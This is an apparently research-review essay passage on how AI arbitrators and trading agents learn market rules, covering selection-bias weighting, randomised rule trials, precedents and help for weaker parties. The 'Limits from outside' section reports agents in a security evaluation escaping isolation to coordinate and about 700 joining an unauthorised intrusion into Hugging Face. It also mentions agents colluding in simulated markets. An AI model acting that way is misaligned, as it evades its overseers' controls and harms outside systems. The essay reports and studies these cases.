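Suppose the first arbitrator reads "prompt" as five days because most of the contracts in its training data came from online retail. An agent learns the rule "prompt means five days" from this ruling, and sellers of custom machine parts start paying for express shipping that their buyers don't need. Later arbitrators all rule the same way, so the term looks clear from the record. A panel of human arbitrators would probably have disagreed at first, which would have shown traders that the question was still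 open.

Settling a term early has some advantages. Traders who dislike the five-day reading can write "ten days" into their contracts, and those who don't care no longer have to argue about it. Language models can also help show where a term is unclear. Posner and Saran describe how Arbel and Hoffman used them to estimate how well different readings fit the words of a contract. In an insurance contract, "heavy rainfall" fitted the word "flood" better than "burst pipe" did. An arbitrator could record such estimates with its ruling, so that later agents would know how close the question had been.

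## Which design choices make good rules more likely?

An arbitrator that records how close a question was makes it easier for somebody to reopen it. Operators and lawmakers could do a good deal more to improve the rules that agents learn, but researchers have tried only some of the remedies on AI agents:

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling and weighting cases | Disputes aren't typical of all deals | Standard statistics, mostly from medicine |
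| Trying rules side by side | Nobody sees how another rule would work | Experiments in small simulated markets |
| Expiry dates, appeals, recorded reasons, narrow rulings | Early mistakes persist | One experiment on fixed rules, otherwise proposals |
| Combining precedents with principles | Written rules are vague | An experiment on content moderation, otherwise proposals |
| Better agents or joint representation for the weaker side | Repeat players and strong agents get their way | A small simulation, otherwise proposals |
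| Limits from outside the market | Collusion and harm to outsiders | Simulations |

### Correcting the record

Suppose 1,000 small deals and 100 large deals go wrong in a marketplace. The seller is at fault in 80 per cent of the small failures and 30 per cent of the large ones. Buyers rarely bother to file a dispute over a small deal:

| | Small deals | Large deals |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 1,000 | 100 |
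| Seller at fault | 800 | 30 |
| Share of failures that buyers file | 2% | 20% |
| Disputes in the record | 20 | 20 |
| Disputes where the seller is at fault | 16 | 6 |

The record contains 40 disputes, and the seller is at fault in 22 of them (55 per cent). The true figure is 830 failures out of 1,100 (75.5 per cent).

Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by weighting each case by one divided by its chance of entering the record. *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization* (2018), a paper on medical genetics, gives the example of a person who had a 20 per cent chance of entering a sample and so counts as five people. Here, each large-deal dispute counts as 5 failures and each small-deal dispute as 50. The seller is then at fault in 16 × 50 + 6 × 5 = 830 failures, which is the true number. A real estimate would be less exact, because one small-deal dispute that went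 the other way would move it by 4.5 percentage points.

*Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, sets out three conditions for this kind of weighting to work. In the marketplace, the operator must know how often buyers file disputes, filing within each group must not depend on who was at fault, and every group must have some chance of entering the record. The draft dispute protocol fails the last condition because its cheapest deals have no dispute period, and weighting can't recover cases that never enter the record.

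The condition about fault is the hardest to check. Suppose sellers who know they were careless with a small deal usually pay the buyer off, so that buyers file disputes over 1.5 per cent of the failures that were the seller's fault and 4 per cent of the others. The record still contains 20 small-deal disputes, so the operator still gives each a weight of 50. But the seller is at fault in only 12 of them, so the weighted estimate falls from 75.5 per cent to 57 per cent.

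*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) found the same problem in a simulation of diagnosing heart patients. Whether a patient was tested depended on two factors, only one of which was available to the diagnostic model. Weighting by that factor alone made no difference, but weighting by both let the model identify sick patients better than chance. More elaborate methods, like the one in *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), combine weights with predictions of the missing outcomes. These methods can still work if either the weights or the predictions are wrong, but they assume that the operator has recorded everything that determines which outcomes are missing.

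A random audit avoids this assumption. If the operator investigated 100 of the 1,100 failures at random, its estimate would typically miss the true share by about 4 points, regardless of how buyers decided what to file. At 5 per investigation, the audit would cost 500. The operator should also sample deals in which nothing went wrong, because the cost of preventing lateness in ordinary deliveries only shows up there. The auditor still has to judge fault correctly, which an AI auditor may not do if it has learned the same custom as the traders.

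### Trying more than one rule

Even a perfect record only describes the rules that people have used. Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin (2011), in *Randomizing Law*, propose that governments run randomised trials of legal rules. They note that much argument about policy is still theoretical, even though Chinese scholars were already debating the effects of state monopolies on salt and iron in 81 B.C. They think politicians who disagree about a rule could agree to test it, since each side would expect the results to prove it right.

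*Neither Consent nor Property* (2025) uses simulations because experimenting with real laws is often impractical, unethical or very expensive. AI agents make experiments easier. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes giving matched populations of agents the same models, tasks and resources but different rules, so that any difference in results comes from the rules.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, ran a small experiment of this kind. Four buyers valued an item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers could supply it for 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best outcome was three trades with a total gain of 120. Chupilkin kept the values and costs the same and changed only how the agents traded:

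| How agents traded | Share of possible gain achieved | Buyers' share of that gain |
|---|---|---|
| A central rule matched the highest bids with the lowest offers | 88.6% | Less than half |
| Agents arrived one at a time and accepted or posted offers | 71.5% | Less than half |
| Sellers posted prices | 66.5% | 83.7% |
| Buyers posted prices | 66.2% | 14.3% |
| Random pairs bargained | 56.4% | About half |

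Whether buyers or sellers posted the prices hardly affected efficiency, but the side that posted them made such generous offers that the other side got most of the gain. An operator that measured only efficiency would miss this effect.

The best rule also depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 81 per cent of the possible gain when random pairs bargained and 35 per cent when agents arrived one at a time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 33 and 81 per cent respectively. Both models are now old, and an operator might have to repeat its trials whenever traders switch to new ones.

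A live trial on late delivery could assign ten markets to each rule at random. The operator should randomise whole markets because agents that trade together learn from one another's deals. Traders also need to know which rule will apply before they can adapt to it. Randomising this way makes the trial less precise, since it gives 20 independent results however many deals each market handles. The trial also has to last long enough for buyers to start keeping spare parts and for sellers to change carriers.

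If each market handles 100 deals, the worse rule wastes 3,000 in total. A million later deals under the better rule would save 3 million, so the market as a whole gains far more from the trial than it loses. But the 1,000 buyers under the worse rule each spend 7 that they wouldn't have spent under seller liability, while their sellers save 4 each. The operator could pay each of these buyers 7 and recover 4 from the seller. It should pay this whether or not the parts arrive late, so that buyers still have a reason to protect themselves. Compensation is less satisfactory if the trial puts people's health at risk or harms households along the route who never agreed to take part.

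### Rules that can change

A rule that performs well in a trial can become harmful later. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) put agents in groups of six and gave each agent 10 tokens per round. Agents could pay into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and split equally. Some groups had no rules, and others voted on their own rules every ten rounds. A third set had to follow rules that an automated search found in advance, using the method of *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026). These rules required agents to pay in all 10 tokens and to punish anyone who didn't.

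The experimenters then cut the multiplier to 0.75 without changing the imposed rules. A score combining productivity, survival and harm, with a maximum of about 0.6, came out as follows:

| Multiplier | No rules | Agents' own rules | Imposed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

With the lower multiplier, six agents who pay in 60 tokens get back only 45. The imposed rules went from the best option to the worst because they forced agents to keep paying. All the agents ran on one older model, gpt-oss-120b, so the effect may be larger or smaller with other models.

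An expiry date forces someone to review a rule, but this does little good if the reviewer just reads the old rulings and renews it. In the earlier cascade, settled lines of rulings were wrong about 25 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for a majority of 11 independent arbitrators. If each fresh examination costs 30, the panel costs 330 and saves about 0.5 per deal on average, so it pays for itself after roughly 650 deals. Eleven copies of one model would cost as much and might be no more accurate than a single copy. Expiry also reduces what repeat players gain from capturing a ruling, but it leaves traders less certain about the rule each time the date approaches.

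Appeals can correct a mistake sooner. Törnberg, who writes mainly about AI agents that do scientific research, suggests drawing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and having them record their judgments before seeing one another's. But a one-off buyer may have no reason to appeal, and nobody appeals against a custom that both sides take for granted. An operator could also send the reviewers a random sample of unappealed rulings.

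The record also has to change when a ruling does. Törnberg proposes a scientific record that records a claim's publication separately from its current standing and links corrections to later work that relied on the claim. A case record could do the same for an overruled decision and the deals it shaped, so that agents wouldn't count them as evidence for the old rule. Labeling a case as overruled may not be enough, since most agents in Vaid's experiment still copied a cheat that an audit had overruled. The operator might have to hide overruled cases from agents. Törnberg runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for research agents with several of the proposed features, but gives no results from it.

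Narrow rulings limit the harm a mistake can do. A ruling on machine parts for remote islands, for example, doesn't affect ordinary deliveries. Similarly, Tang and colleagues' tests of memory updates kept lessons from spreading beyond the tasks where they worked. But it might take ten disputes to settle what one broad ruling would have, and traders have to guess until then.

### Precedents and principles

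Written rules can be too vague for a borderline case, and past cases can show what the rules mean. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) compared the two forms of guidance for moderating comments in three Reddit communities and for rating how toxic posts were for two groups of people. The 95 participants read either written guidelines or 15 similar past cases. Those given cases marked which ones applied, and the outcomes of the marked cases determined the decision.

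In four of the five groups, precedents raised accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points over written guidelines. Language models that followed the same procedure gained 21 to 33 points. Making the precedents binding seemed to matter, because when people in those four groups read the past cases but decided for themselves, they were not detectably more accurate than with guidelines.

This is good evidence that precedents make decisions more consistent, but "accurate" here meant matching the group's own earlier judgments. In a market where buyers always bore the loss, an arbitrator that kept making them bear it would also score well. The result also seems to conflict with Yao's experiment, in which correctly marked past cases made strong models agree less with human judges. The most likely explanation is that Yao's judges applied a written policy, while Reddit communities have unwritten standards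 that an outsider can learn only from cases.

Caputo (2026) argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that AI needs both principles and cases. A developer can train a model on the principle of doing what is "good for humanity", but the model fills in the meaning from its training data in ways that are hard to predict. Cases make the principle more specific. But any two cases are alike in countless ways, so the model also needs principles to identify which similarities matter.

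Caputo proposes that members of the public choose principles, a model generates borderline cases, and the public decides them. People with different principles will sometimes choose the same outcome. One person might hold a seller liable for an ordinary late delivery because sellers can prevent it cheaply, and another because sellers should keep their promises. The model can treat their shared answer as settled without deciding which reason is right. A late delivery to a remote area might divide them, which would show the developer where the principles conflict.

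The public could also correct how a model extends its cases, as Congress does when it passes a law to overturn a court decision. Later courts can then reason from the correction. Caputo has not tested the combined system and says experiments are needed to find out what works.

### Helping the weaker side

A correct record and a revisable rule do little for people whose agents can't use them. Krier proposes either agent vouchers or a basic service similar to public defenders. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) discusses "universal basic agency", under which everyone would be entitled to a sufficiently good agent even if others could afford better ones. It leaves open whether governments should provide that agent or subsidise private ones.

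Based on Project Deal's results, a buyer would gain from any upgrade that cost less than $2.45 per deal. Most of that gain would come at the seller's expense, so upgrades would do more to reduce unfairness than to reduce waste.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes another suggestion, to certify agents so that they deal only with others of similar ability. This might work between individuals, but a large retailer's agent may be more capable than any of its customers' agents, and the rule would then stop those customers from buying from the retailer.

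Subsidies may also help the people who receive them more than they improve the rules. If the state paid a one-off buyer's trial costs, the buyer could demand a larger settlement from a regular seller but would still settle, and later buyers would be no better off. Changing the rule requires someone who represents all the buyers.

A public agent that served every buyer could fill this role without having to organise them, if it considered future buyers before accepting a settlement. It would then be a repeat player too, and might defend seller liability even after that rule had become wasteful. It could also make the same mistake for every buyer at once.

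If agents cost nothing to use, they might flood arbitrators with baseless claims. In a model from *AI and the law* (2024), cheaper filing can change the number of such claims but not how fast the law changes, because baseless claims never reach trial. That would protect the rules from the flood, though defendants would still have to spend money on settling.

### Limits from outside

Giving buyers and sellers better agents doesn't help the households that breathe the delivery trucks' fumes. Agents can also develop norms that work against everyone else. Törnberg recounts that in an OpenAI security evaluation in July 2026, about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and developed shared conventions. About 700 then took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face,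 a company that hosts AI models.

Agents may not impose effective limits on themselves. In 30 runs by Niranjani and colleagues, agents that voted on their own rules never proposed paying to punish rule-breakers, though the automated search found such punishment useful. Telling agents not to misbehave may not be enough either. *Institutional AI* (2026) studied simulated markets in which agents could collude by dividing products among themselves. Enforcing rules while the agents traded reduced collusion more than banning it in their instructions did.

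Such enforcement can do little to help ordinary bargaining. When Niranjani and colleagues let agents trade resources in pairs, neither imposed rules nor the agents' own rules made a detectable difference. The right offer depended on what the other agent privately wanted, which no general rule could provide.

Someone also has to decide which limits should be hard to change. In *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, Ghoroghi (2026) suggests a test adapted from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. It compares the worst harm that absent people could suffer if those present were free to amend a rule with the worst loss that could result from making the rule rigid. If the harm is greater, the rule belongs in a constitution.

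By this test, a limit on fumes should be hard to amend, because buyers and sellers would both be tempted to relax it, which would harm the households. The default rule on late delivery should be easy to amend, because the traders themselves bear the consequences. Ghoroghi proposes an independent system that would block forbidden actions before they happened, give reasons for each block, and offer a right of appeal. The proposal is a research agenda for buildings and cities, and nobody has tested the whole arrangement.

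A vote gives such limits some legitimacy but doesn't make them fair. About 1,000 members of the public helped Anthropic draw up a set of principles for its models. Caputo points out that the set included principles with majority support but left out those of a dissenting minority. In a market with 1,000 buyers and 100 sellers, the buyers could vote to give themselves the gains. Caputo would therefore add higher-ranking principles that protect minorities.

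### Whom did simulated legal systems protect?

In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated a company and three workers over four months, with the DeepSeek-Chat model making every decision. The company tried to maximise profit, and the workers could negotiate, sue, protest or strike. One version had no law. In another, an AI legislature started with no laws and periodically reviewed the workers' lawsuits to decide whether to write any.

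The workers' welfare, a score based on cash, hours, wages and spending on safety, averaged 58.75 without law and 67.52 with evolving law. Without law, strikes won small concessions until the company offered bonuses to some workers. It tried this eight times in six runs, and in seven of those attempts fewer than two workers kept protesting. With evolving law, the company looked for another loophole after each new rule, but the workers' welfare eventually settled at a higher level.

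The experimenters then corrupted the legal system, which had protected the workers, so that any ruling or law in the workers' favour had a 70 per cent chance of being reversed. The corrupted system helped the company to suppress the workers, who filed 3.7 lawsuits per run instead of 7, while the company's lawsuits rose from 0.8 to 4.3.

Starting with basic labour protections worked better than starting from nothing. With those protections, the workers' score was 74.72, but it fell to 69.63 if they had to pay a fee and lose working time to sue. Wang and colleagues suggest subsidising such lawsuits.

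Each version ran only six times and the scores varied widely, so the differences in welfare could be due to chance. The rise in the company's lawsuits is much clearer. The welfare score also leaves out the company's profits, so the experiment is evidence about who gained protection, not about whether the laws were efficient.

### Does this bring back the central planner?

Learning rules from deals was appealing because nobody had to know the right rule in advance. Krier, following the economist Friedrich Hayek, argues that planners lack the local knowledge each person has, so their rules end up crude. An operator that chooses which deals to audit, what a trial should measure and which limits are permanent looks rather like a planner. It may also have its own interests. If sellers pay its fees, it might define a successful trial as one with many sales.

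The common-pot experiment supports this objection, since the imposed rules failed when conditions changed, while the agents' own rules adapted. But a market can't avoid having rules. The most decentralised arrangement in Chupilkin's experiment, random pairs, achieved the smallest share of the possible gains. Even Krier wants the state to set the outer limits on what agents may do.

The objection is weakest against audits and recorded reasons, because these give traders more information and leave them free to write their own terms. It is stronger against a mandatory rule on late delivery, because buyers and sellers know their own costs better than any operator does. It is weaker when a trade harms outsiders, because the traders' local knowledge doesn't include how the fumes affect the households.

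Better data wouldn't remove every difficult choice. Ghoroghi cites a 1983 theorem by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite about two people who each privately know what a deal is worth to them. The theorem shows that, in general, no bargaining system can achieve every worthwhile deal, run without outside money and leave both sides willing to take part. A designer therefore has to let some worthwhile deals fail, find an outsider to cover the shortfall, or make some people trade at a loss.
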